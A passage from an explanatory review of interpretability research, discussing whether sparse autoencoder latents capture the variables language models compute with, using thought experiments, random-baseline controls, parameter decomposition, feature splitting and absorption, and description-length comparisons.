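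Swapping x or y alone within the subspace should also fail, and rival variables such as y + z should fail where x + y succeeds. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which later quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same. For instance, if V feeds several later computations, changing it should affect all of them consistently. It is harder for an arbitrary map to satisfy these predictions than to match the final output.

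Some networks may use a variable only for certain inputs. After their mixed results with x + y, Pîslar and colleagues allowed different groups of inputs to have different variables. They did the same with a version of GPT-2 small trained on 64 short logic problems. For one pair of variables, each variable alone gave perfectly accurate swaps on at most half of the problems, while an algorithm combining the two did so on 75%. This description uses both classes and variables, since an input's class determines which variable applies. However, the researchers formed the classes by checking which swaps succeeded. Without a separate rule for assigning problems to classes, the combined algorithm describes where each variable works but not what determines which one the network uses.

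## Whether sparse features are the variables a network uses

An interchange intervention can only test a variable that someone has already proposed. In a large language model, researchers often don't know which variables to propose, so they take candidates from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to find quantities that are zero on most inputs. But a thought experiment about drawing animals suggests that many of the variables a network computes with are not sparse in this way.

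### The giraffe and the unicorn

Imagine a transformer that draws whatever animal a user asks for. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first thirty layers process the request and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and length of tail.
2. The next thirty layers work out the shapes in the picture from these fifty numbers alone.
3. A researcher trains an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. The SAE would probably return latents for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on. A larger SAE might add "fat giraffe".
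4. If the researcher sets the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, even if its training data contained none and the first thirty layers could not have produced those settings.
5. So the second half of the network computes with the attributes, while the latents describe the animals in the data.

The first two steps are stipulations, but the third is a prediction about SAEs. The sparsity penalty should favour "giraffe" for the same reason it favoured "regg" over "red" plus "egg", but much more strongly. If an activation vector has length 1 and all fifty attributes contribute equally, at about 0.14 each, the latent activations sum to 7.1 when the SAE uses the attributes and 1 when it uses "giraffe".

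The unicorn resembles the unseen red cube, except that an SAE with features for a thousand animals could probably reconstruct the unicorn's activation by adding several of them, perhaps a lot of "horse" and a little "narwhal". But the researcher couldn't learn from that sum that later layers use the length of the horn.

The example rests on a more general claim that good summary variables can vary independently. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas because neither determines the other, so two numbers cover a huge range of states. The animal latents are different, because an activation that contains "giraffe" almost never contains "elephant" too. A network under pressure to store information compactly would tend to compress mutually exclusive variables like these into a few that are active together.

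Someone who accepts all this can still defend SAEs on the grounds that their latents are a readable vocabulary. If a latent for "red square" is active, the network must have information about redness and squareness, and researchers can work out from later layers how it uses each. The counterargument is that the network's own neurons also contain all of this information, without any reconstruction error. If researchers have to study later layers to find the variables, they still have to do most of the work themselves. The defence seems right about what information is present, but it doesn't help much with predicting the unicorn.

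### Many tasks, few at once

Another reply is that a language model differs from the drawing network. The drawing network does one thing on every input, so fifty numbers are enough to describe its state. A language model can do a vast number of things but does only a few of them on any one input. A complete set of variables would include the height of the animal in a picture, the mood of a Latin verb and the current position in a piece of Rust code. Most combinations of these never occur, and the model doesn't have enough dimensions to give each variable its own axis.

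On this view, a model's variables can be dense within a task and sparse across tasks. All fifty animal attributes may be active together, but only when the model is dealing with animals. An SAE could then find the attributes because its dictionary is limited. A dictionary of 100,000 latents can cover 2,000 tasks with fifty latents each, but only 100 tasks with a thousand each. The sparsity penalty still favours one latent per animal, but the limited dictionary size favours latents for the attributes.

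The reply shows that the giraffe result isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that balancing the two pressures yields the variables that later layers use, since neither pressure depends on what those variables are. Even according to the reply, an SAE with a large dictionary and only one task would behave as the thought experiment predicts, so the outcome may depend on how the dictionary's size compares with the number of tasks.

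### Latents from random networks

The thought experiment suggests that SAEs may detect structure in the data rather than anything the network has learned. As with learned rotations, researchers can test this using a control network with random weights, where any meaningful latents must come from the data or the architecture.

Bricken and colleagues ran this control on their one-layer model in 2023. Many latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The researchers could not interpret others, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

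Another group did the same with the MLP layers of the language model Pythia-70m. After they randomised its weights, most latents had no obvious pattern and were active on more than 10% of tokens. The most interesting ones again responded to single tokens. When they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and randomised everything else, some latents responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

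Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) got what looks like the opposite result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies, they drew each matrix from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In others, they used the model's weights from before training.

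The researchers scored latents automatically. One language model read examples of text that activated a latent and wrote an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. The automatic scores evidently measure something, but they don't show whether a network has been trained.

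Multiplication by random weights doesn't remove sparse structure from the input. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz and most entries of z are zero. After a layer with weights W, the activation is

Wx = (WD)z

This is a sparse sum with the same coefficients but a different dictionary, so an SAE could recover z even though W is random. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

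These results conflict less than they seem to. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one participant points out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain automatically. A language model can check a simple hypothesis such as "active on the word *nature*" almost perfectly. A random network with many such latents therefore gets a high average score, even though a person reading through them would find them dull.

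Heap and colleagues' own data support this explanation. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, but in random models the latents stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Model size also matters, because the gap between trained and random scores was larger in small models like those in the earlier controls. Heap and colleagues argue that average scores are poor evidence that SAEs find more in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

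A clear difference between trained and random networks would show that training created the structure the SAE found. It wouldn't answer the giraffe argument, because a trained network could have neat clusters for animals and still compute with the animals' attributes.

### Random autoencoders on trained networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary vectors at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the dictionary. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the dictionary vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. If the usual tests detect real features, a fully trained SAE should score much better on them than any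 of these baselines.

The main comparison used activations from language models such as Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from its best latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For causal editing, the researchers replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. A high score doesn't by itself show that the latents are variables the model uses, because the method learns which latents to replace, and with 73,728 to choose from it can find a combination that works even when their directions are partly random.

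The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its vectors a lot. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that starting point. This is a large change in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter baselines did noticeably worse on some tests. With completely fixed dictionary vectors, the SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on causal editing, though it matched the trained SAE at predicting concepts in one setting, with an accuracy of 0.70. So learning does affect the test scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the right directions.

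Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. The failure therefore depends on the design of the SAE and on the data, but explained variance did not reveal it in the more realistic case of unequal frequencies.

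### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

A network might use both animals and attributes as variables. Suppose a language model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional part of its activation space whose axes are attributes. Some circuits look up facts about particular animals, so they read the "elephant" or "parrot" direction. Others read attributes. One might connect furry animals with allergies, and another might use the "size" direction for houses and economies as well as animals.

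Work with SAEs usually assumes three things about such features:

- Each feature is a single number.
- A circuit can read that number by taking a dot product with a fixed vector.
- The activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its vector.

The last assumption may seem to follow from the others, but it doesn't. Write cᵢ for the value of animal i and fᵢ for its vector, and write bⱼ and gⱼ for the value and vector of attribute j. Either set describes the whole activation:

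a = Σ cᵢfᵢ and a = Σ bⱼgⱼ

A dictionary with all 1,050 vectors, and with the features' true values as coefficients, would give

Σ cᵢfᵢ + Σ bⱼgⱼ = 2a

which is twice the actual activation. The researcher can correct the total by giving the animals a weight t and the attributes a weight 1 − t:

a = t Σ cᵢfᵢ + (1 − t) Σ bⱼgⱼ

But the coefficients are then no longer the numbers that the circuits use. Shortening the dictionary vectors instead would preserve the coefficients but not fix the resulting description of the circuits.

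A version with two attributes shows why. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.6, 0.8). For a bear, the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and a circuit that reads the bear direction gets 1. If t is ½, the dictionary divides this reading into three parts:

½ × 1 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.6) + ½ × (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.32 = 1

Half of the reading seems to come from "bear" and the other half from size and furriness, although the circuit reads only one direction. In the full example, a circuit for elephants would have fifty extra connections to attributes, and a circuit for size would have a thousand extra connections to animals. The direct connection carries a share t of the reading in animal circuits and 1 − t in attribute circuits, so improving one kind of circuit makes the other worse. Using only animals (t = 1) makes the animal circuits simple and the attribute circuits complicated,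 and t = 0 does the reverse.

Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that most interpretability work could easily adapt to features with several dimensions, but would be "back to the drawing board" if representations were not mathematically linear. The example of the thousand animals suggests a further possibility, in which every feature is one-dimensional and linearly readable, and either set of features adds up correctly by itself, yet no single dictionary gives a simple account of all the circuits.

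### Is an elephant more than its attributes?

Some readers object that this network has no real "elephant" feature, because it represents an elephant only as a bundle of attributes. It couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes, and it couldn't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, such as a small, pink, furry one. To do that, it would need a separate label that means "elephant" whatever the animal looks like.

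The network can still represent a tiny elephant, up to a point. Suppose the "elephant" vector has length 1 and a component of 0.14 along the size direction. Subtracting one unit of size lowers the reading for "elephant" from 1 to 0.86, so circuits that store facts about elephants still work. The reading for size falls from 0.14 to −0.86. The network can't set all fifty attributes freely and still represent the elephant, but randomly placed features would also interfere with each other if many were active at once in fifty dimensions.

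More importantly, some circuits read the elephant direction in particular. They could also be accurately described as reading a mixture of fifty attributes or a mixture of neurons, but researchers look for features because such descriptions are hard to understand.

A follow-up objection is that, after later training, different circuits may no longer read the same thing as "elephant". Suppose the network learns a new attribute, such as how many points an animal's name is worth in Scrabble. New circuits may include this attribute in what they read as "elephant", while older ones do not. The reply is that this can happen in any network whose representations shift during training. A good method should then show two related directions instead of merging them into one feature.

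The disagreement depends on what counts as a feature. Animals and attributes both qualify if a feature only has to be a direction that a circuit reads, but not if researchers must also be able to change each feature without changing the others, because changing "elephant" always changes some attributes. Causal abstraction assigns each variable to a separate part of the network, so it could test the animals or the attributes, but not both in one alignment.

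### Knowledge without a feature

Both thought experiments assume that the network encodes its variables somewhere in its activations. Lewis Smith, arguing against the strong feature hypothesis, questions whether it always does. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, disputed the idea that a complete catalogue of features, each with one clear meaning, would explain a model, but did not argue for abandoning SAEs.

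Part of the case draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet represents a price explicitly, because one cell contains it. A chess program may follow the rule for moving a knight without storing it anywhere, because the rule is implicit in how the program's parts work together. Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may choose one move over another because of the results of a search 200 moves deep, and it represents that choice explicitly but perhaps not the reasons for it.

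Smith also doubts that a feature has one meaning in every context. When Smith looked at a particular grammatical circuit in small Pythia models, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but across the whole dataset many of them seemed to have narrower roles. Even if a latent is correctly labelled as responding to Arabic text, it may detect the alphabet or something about the grammar, and a researcher would have to look at what feeds into it to find out.

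The argument suggests that the usual order of work, finding features and then connecting them into circuits, may be backwards. Circuits may come first, and features may be by-products of some circuits that appear in the activations. The argument does not show that language models lack explicit features, and the chess example relies on a search that runs outside the neural network.

### Decomposing the weights

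Parameter decomposition starts from the circuits. Instead of dividing activations into a sum of features, it divides the network's weights into a sum of simple parts. In the simplest case, each part of a weight matrix W is a product of two vectors:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Given an activation a, each part of the matrix multiplies u by the dot product of v and a. So v is the direction the part reads and u is the direction it writes (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026). Researchers can infer the features from the directions the parts read.

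This avoids the problem of the 1,050 features. If one part reads the bear direction, (0.6, 0.8), and another reads the size direction, (1, 0), their values for a bear are 1 and 0.6. The two vectors don't have to add up to the activation, because only the weights have to add up.

Researchers can divide a matrix into such parts in many ways, so they need further conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three: the parts must sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible. An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated how much each part mattered to a given output, ran the network with only the most important parts, and trained the parts so that the output stayed the same. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of memory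 and computation.

The stochastic method uses the two-vector parts above. It also trains a separate function to predict which parts are necessary for a given input, then scales the others down by random amounts to check that the output doesn't change. In toy networks, it recovered known mechanisms better than the earlier method. Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith (2025) extended it to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and in GPT-2 small they found parts that corresponded to "golf" and "basketball".

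Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, replaced some of the random checks with a worst-case search. For each input, it looks for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts that does the most damage when partly or fully switched on. Training then adjusts the parts to reduce this damage.

This condition matters for the giraffe argument. Suppose a layer has one part that reads size, and a decomposition replaces it with a thousand parts, one for each animal. With only the giraffe's part switched on, the output for a giraffe could be exactly right. But the elephant's part would also respond to the giraffe's activation, because the two directions overlap. Switching that part on too would change the output, so the decomposition would fail the test. This test does not apply to an ordinary SAE, because its encoder can keep "elephant" at zero whenever "giraffe"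 is active.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 parts available to it, and the model needed an average of 205 of these for each token. When they trained decompositions with between half and four times as many available parts, the number in use hardly changed. In transcoders, which are sparse models trained to predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

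Many of the parts had recognisable roles, and some showed structure that researchers would miss by studying one attention head at a time. For example, one pair of parts worked across several heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed one member of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply.

One part of the model helped it complete emoticons, for example by predicting the character after a colon. The researchers also edited by hand the direction that this part writes, so that the model would predict "o" instead, and it did so more often. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. The edit is still evidence about features, because the researchers predicted its effect from what the part reads and writes.

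The decomposition is far from exact. With only the parts it marks as needed, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. In the worst-case test, the difference between the model's predictions and the original ones, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, but 40 after 320 steps. Some parts that the method marks as unneeded can therefore matter a great deal in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit tiny interactions that never matter in practice, but they would like much more robustness than they have.

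The researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* as a sign that the approach is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That is still uncertain, because the model they studied has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method also doesn't yet describe how the parts interact in the nonlinear steps between the matrices, only what each part reads and writes.

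Dense variables, which motivated the argument, may be the hardest case. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one contributor says that the method should in theory separate two circuits that are both active on a large share of inputs, but doubts that it can do so reliably yet. In the drawing network, every picture needs all fifty attributes. Fifty parts that each read a mixture of attributes would be just as sparse as fifty that read one each, so the method could show that the network doesn't read "giraffe" and still fail to find "size" and "furriness". Separating these attributes may be easier in a language model. If the model uses size without furriness when it compares houses, separating the two reduces the number of parts it needs for the comparison.

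## How the size of the dictionary changes the features found

Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE before training it, and the features they find depend on that number. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents on their one-layer language model, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three such latents and one of 16,384 had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

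Some splits matched real differences in the model's predictions. One of the three base64 latents responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit latent lowered the predicted probability of a digit coming next, which is correct because neighbouring digits normally form a single token. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. But the splits did not form a neat tree, since latents could also merge as the dictionary grew.

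### Why sparsity rewards combinations

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on every input. It could also have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", with only one active on every input. The nine latents lower the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

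Enlarging the dictionary can replace features for intermediate variables with features for classes of inputs, because a large dictionary may have room for a separate feature for every combination of the variables' values, while a small one does not.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this process can end with one latent per datapoint, which is an optimal solution in a wide enough dictionary. If two latents are active on one input, an SAE with a spare latent can point that latent straight at the input's activation and use it alone. This takes less total activation than using the two latents, because a straight route to a point is shorter than one with a bend. Datapoints can share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant term. For this training objective, an unlimited dictionary could therefore return a list of memorised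 inputs, contrary to the conjecture about true features.

Splitting can also occur when the data has no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100-dimensional space. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents did better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7.

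These results concern the best possible dictionaries, which training may not reach. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features, and none merged features in the way theory predicts.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

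Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. They then copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. A copied latent that lowers the reconstruction error is "novel", because it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. One that raises the error is a "reconstruction latent", because the smaller SAE already covers that information and the stitched SAE now adds it twice.

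Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so as a shortcut the researchers counted a latent as novel if its dictionary vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller dictionary. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were novel compared with the 768 in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

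Reconstruction latents had to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. On average, these swaps lowered both the reconstruction error and L0, the number of latents active per input. Some of the new latents resembled several old ones, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

As the dictionary grew from 3,072 latents, L0 stayed between 42 and 44, while the error fell from 1.89 to 1.14. L0 should have fallen if the larger dictionaries had only combined existing latents, so the results suggest that they used some of their extra latents for combinations and others for information that had been missing.

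### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents have parts. They treated the 49,152 dictionary vectors of one SAE as data and trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to rebuild each vector from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four on average. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

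The researchers wanted to know whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic. The novel latents are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE suggests that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. The set is not unique either, because no dictionary size was clearly the right one. Dictionaries of the same size can still be fairly similar. In two SAEs with 3,072 latents and different starting weights, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

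The evidence about atomic units is the weakest. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the dictionary vectors, and the rest might include what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE rebuilt the vectors, but activations and interventions were not tested, so it is unclear how it relates to the model's own units. In the earlier example of a thousand animals, the elephant vector is also a sum of attributes, but some circuits use the elephant direction itself. "Einstein" could likewise have parts and still be a variable that the network uses.

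Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

### Latents with gaps in them

A latent can also appear to represent a general property while missing some of its cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to respond to any token starting with "s". It did not activate on the token "short", even though the model could name that word's first letter. A latent for "short" activated instead.

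The "short" latent carried the information about the letter. Its dictionary vector contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off greatly lowered the model's score for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from its vector, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption.

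Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for the same reason that combinations do. If s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, then the activation for the word "short" is s + t, because the word always has both properties. With a latent for each direction, the penalty on this word is 2. If the "short" latent points along s + t and the "starts with S" latent stays off, the penalty is 1.41. The penalty on other words starting with "s" doesn't change. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the SAE doesn't need extra latents as it did for the nine coloured shapes.

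Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. Superposition wasn't involved, because 50 dimensions are more than enough for four features.

Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. If "labrador" has its own latent, the "dog" latent must become something like "any other dog". So when an SAE's latents don't form a hierarchy, that isn't evidence that the network lacks one.

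Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Average rates reached about 35%, but Shi and colleagues point out that this figure depends on hand-picked thresholds and covers only first-letter features. Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably misses some cases. Because of absorption, a latent that seems to detect deceptive text, for example, could fail to activate on some kinds of deception.

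### The wrong number of active latents

The wrong level of sparsity can cause errors even when the dictionary is the right size. In the main toy model of *Sparse but Wrong*, 50 correlated features lie at right angles in 100 dimensions, and 11 are active on an average input. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of several features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

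Mixing features lowers an SAE's reconstruction error when the SAE can't activate a latent for every feature present. Each active latent can include a little of the features that usually accompany its own, and subtract some of those that rarely do. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and by that measure they would have chosen the mixed dictionary over the correct one.

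A strong sparsity penalty can also merge specific features into a general one. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, where k members are present at once and each adds its own vector of length α to a shared direction. Using only a latent for the shared direction saves k − 1 active latents but adds an error of α²k. It becomes the cheaper option when the penalty per latent exceeds

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

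For two fruits with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, though here the general latent replaces the specific ones.

In a language model, nobody knows the true L0. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from the overlap between dictionary vectors, because vectors that mix the same features become more alike. In the toy model, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and near that value, small groups of latents were also best at predicting concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the overlap sometimes barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one.

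A correct L0 also requires a definite list of features. Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated features, in which case an SAE that merges them describes the network correctly. And if a network computes with dense attributes, as in the giraffe argument, the right number of active latents could differ greatly between tasks.

### Counting bits

L0 doesn't include the cost of choosing from a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to measure an SAE by its description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone who has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender has to specify its value, which takes B bits, and which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits. This gives an upper bound:

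description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways to send an activation from GPT-2, with 7 bits for each number:

| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The 768 raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token input | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

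The paper gives 13,993 bits for the list of inputs, which is 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds these numbers, so the total should be 2,006. With this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and the list of inputs is shorter than the raw activations. The comparison also favours the SAE because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

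The bound leaves out the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues include this number in their definition, but treat it as a constant that becomes negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for an SAE of fixed size, but not for a list that grows with every input.

Suppose we list only the inputs in a dataset of 300 million tokens, the number on which Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs. Naming one of 300 million entries takes about 28 bits, so the bound gives 35 bits per token. Memorising the dataset therefore takes far fewer bits per token than using the SAE. But each entry also needs a dictionary vector of 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits. With these bits included, the list takes 5,411 bits per token, slightly more than the raw activations. The SAE's 25,000 vectors add less than half a bit per token.

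Some later methods directly penalise the use of dictionary vectors. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each vector in use, equal to the largest value its latent takes on any input. A vector used on many inputs therefore adds no more to the total penalty than one used equally strongly on a single input.

Researchers can also use description length to compare different kinds of dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups dictionary vectors into small blocks that switch on together, so that one block can represent a feature with several dimensions. The largest share of the bits went to identifying which parts were active, and identifying one block takes fewer bits than identifying several separate latents. At every dictionary size tested, blocks described the activations of the image model DINOv3 in fewer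 bits than an ordinary SAE did. Blocks of two to four dimensions worked best.

### When a combination deserves its own latent

Sparsity always favours a separate latent for a combination, but description length does so only if the combination is common enough. Suppose that properties A and B each occur on 10% of inputs and are either present or absent. A suitable code can send a latent that is active with probability p in an average of

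H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The SAE could have one latent for A and one for B, at a cost of H(0.1) + H(0.1). Or it could have three latents that are never active together, for A alone, B alone and both. The result depends on how often A and B coincide:

| How often A and B coincide | Separate latents | Split latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.938 bits | 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits |
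| 9% of inputs | 0.938 bits | 2 × H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598 bits |

Splitting gives a slightly longer description if the properties A and B are independent, and a much shorter one if they nearly always occur together. The description is the same length with or without splitting when A and B coincide on about 2.5% of inputs. Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, from 0.2 to 0.19 if the properties are independent and to 0.11 if they nearly always occur together.

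The same approach can favour hierarchies, which optimising for sparsity eliminates. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573 bits. If the sender instead reports whether there is an animal and, only when there is, whether it is a bird, the message needs 0.569 bits. The saving is tiny here, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter.

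These figures depend on coding each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this so that people can understand each latent without keeping track of all the others. Coding A and B jointly would take 0.595 bits when they coincide on 9% of inputs, whichever set of latents the SAE used. The saving from splitting therefore reflects a correlation in the data, and doesn't show that the network treats the combination as a unit.

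### Digits, strokes and fragments

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with various widths and levels of sparsity on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept those with the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. Their descriptions were long because identifying one of so many latents takes many bits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments, and their descriptions were long because each one had to include many values. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

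Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and the method found them without anyone specifying them. However, the SAEs worked directly on the images, so there was no network computation to compare the strokes with.

The method has worked less well elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues earlier looked for the dictionary with the least total information, counting both the SAE and the data, but this did not generally pick out dictionaries that seemed interpretable. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active latents and a low error scored better than sparser ones. *Sparse but Wrong* adds that description lengths can only be compared between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction errors, so the method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given width.

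### Is the shortest description the one the network uses?

There is some reason to think that networks favour descriptions that reuse a few parts, because a network has limited room and such descriptions can save space. For example, the transformers that tracked five independent processes separately used far fewer dimensions than a joint description would have needed. Shorter descriptions also often generalise better. A list of variables such as colour and shape, for instance, can predict a red cube even if none has been seen before.

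The shortest description of a network's activations depends on the data as well as the network. Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 small's activations for English web text, using a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. Among 3,700 latents, no pair violated the condition on English text, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, rarely active in English, was active on French text whenever a certain grammatical latent was. An optimal dictionary for French would have to divide these activations differently, even though GPT-2's weights are the same for both languages.

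Description length also doesn't account for how later layers use the latents. A later layer that uses only colour needs three connections from the six separate colour and shape latents, but nine from the nine combined ones. Including these connections in the description would favour the variables that the network uses, but it might still favour the wrong ones, because a trained network may compute something in a longer way than necessary.

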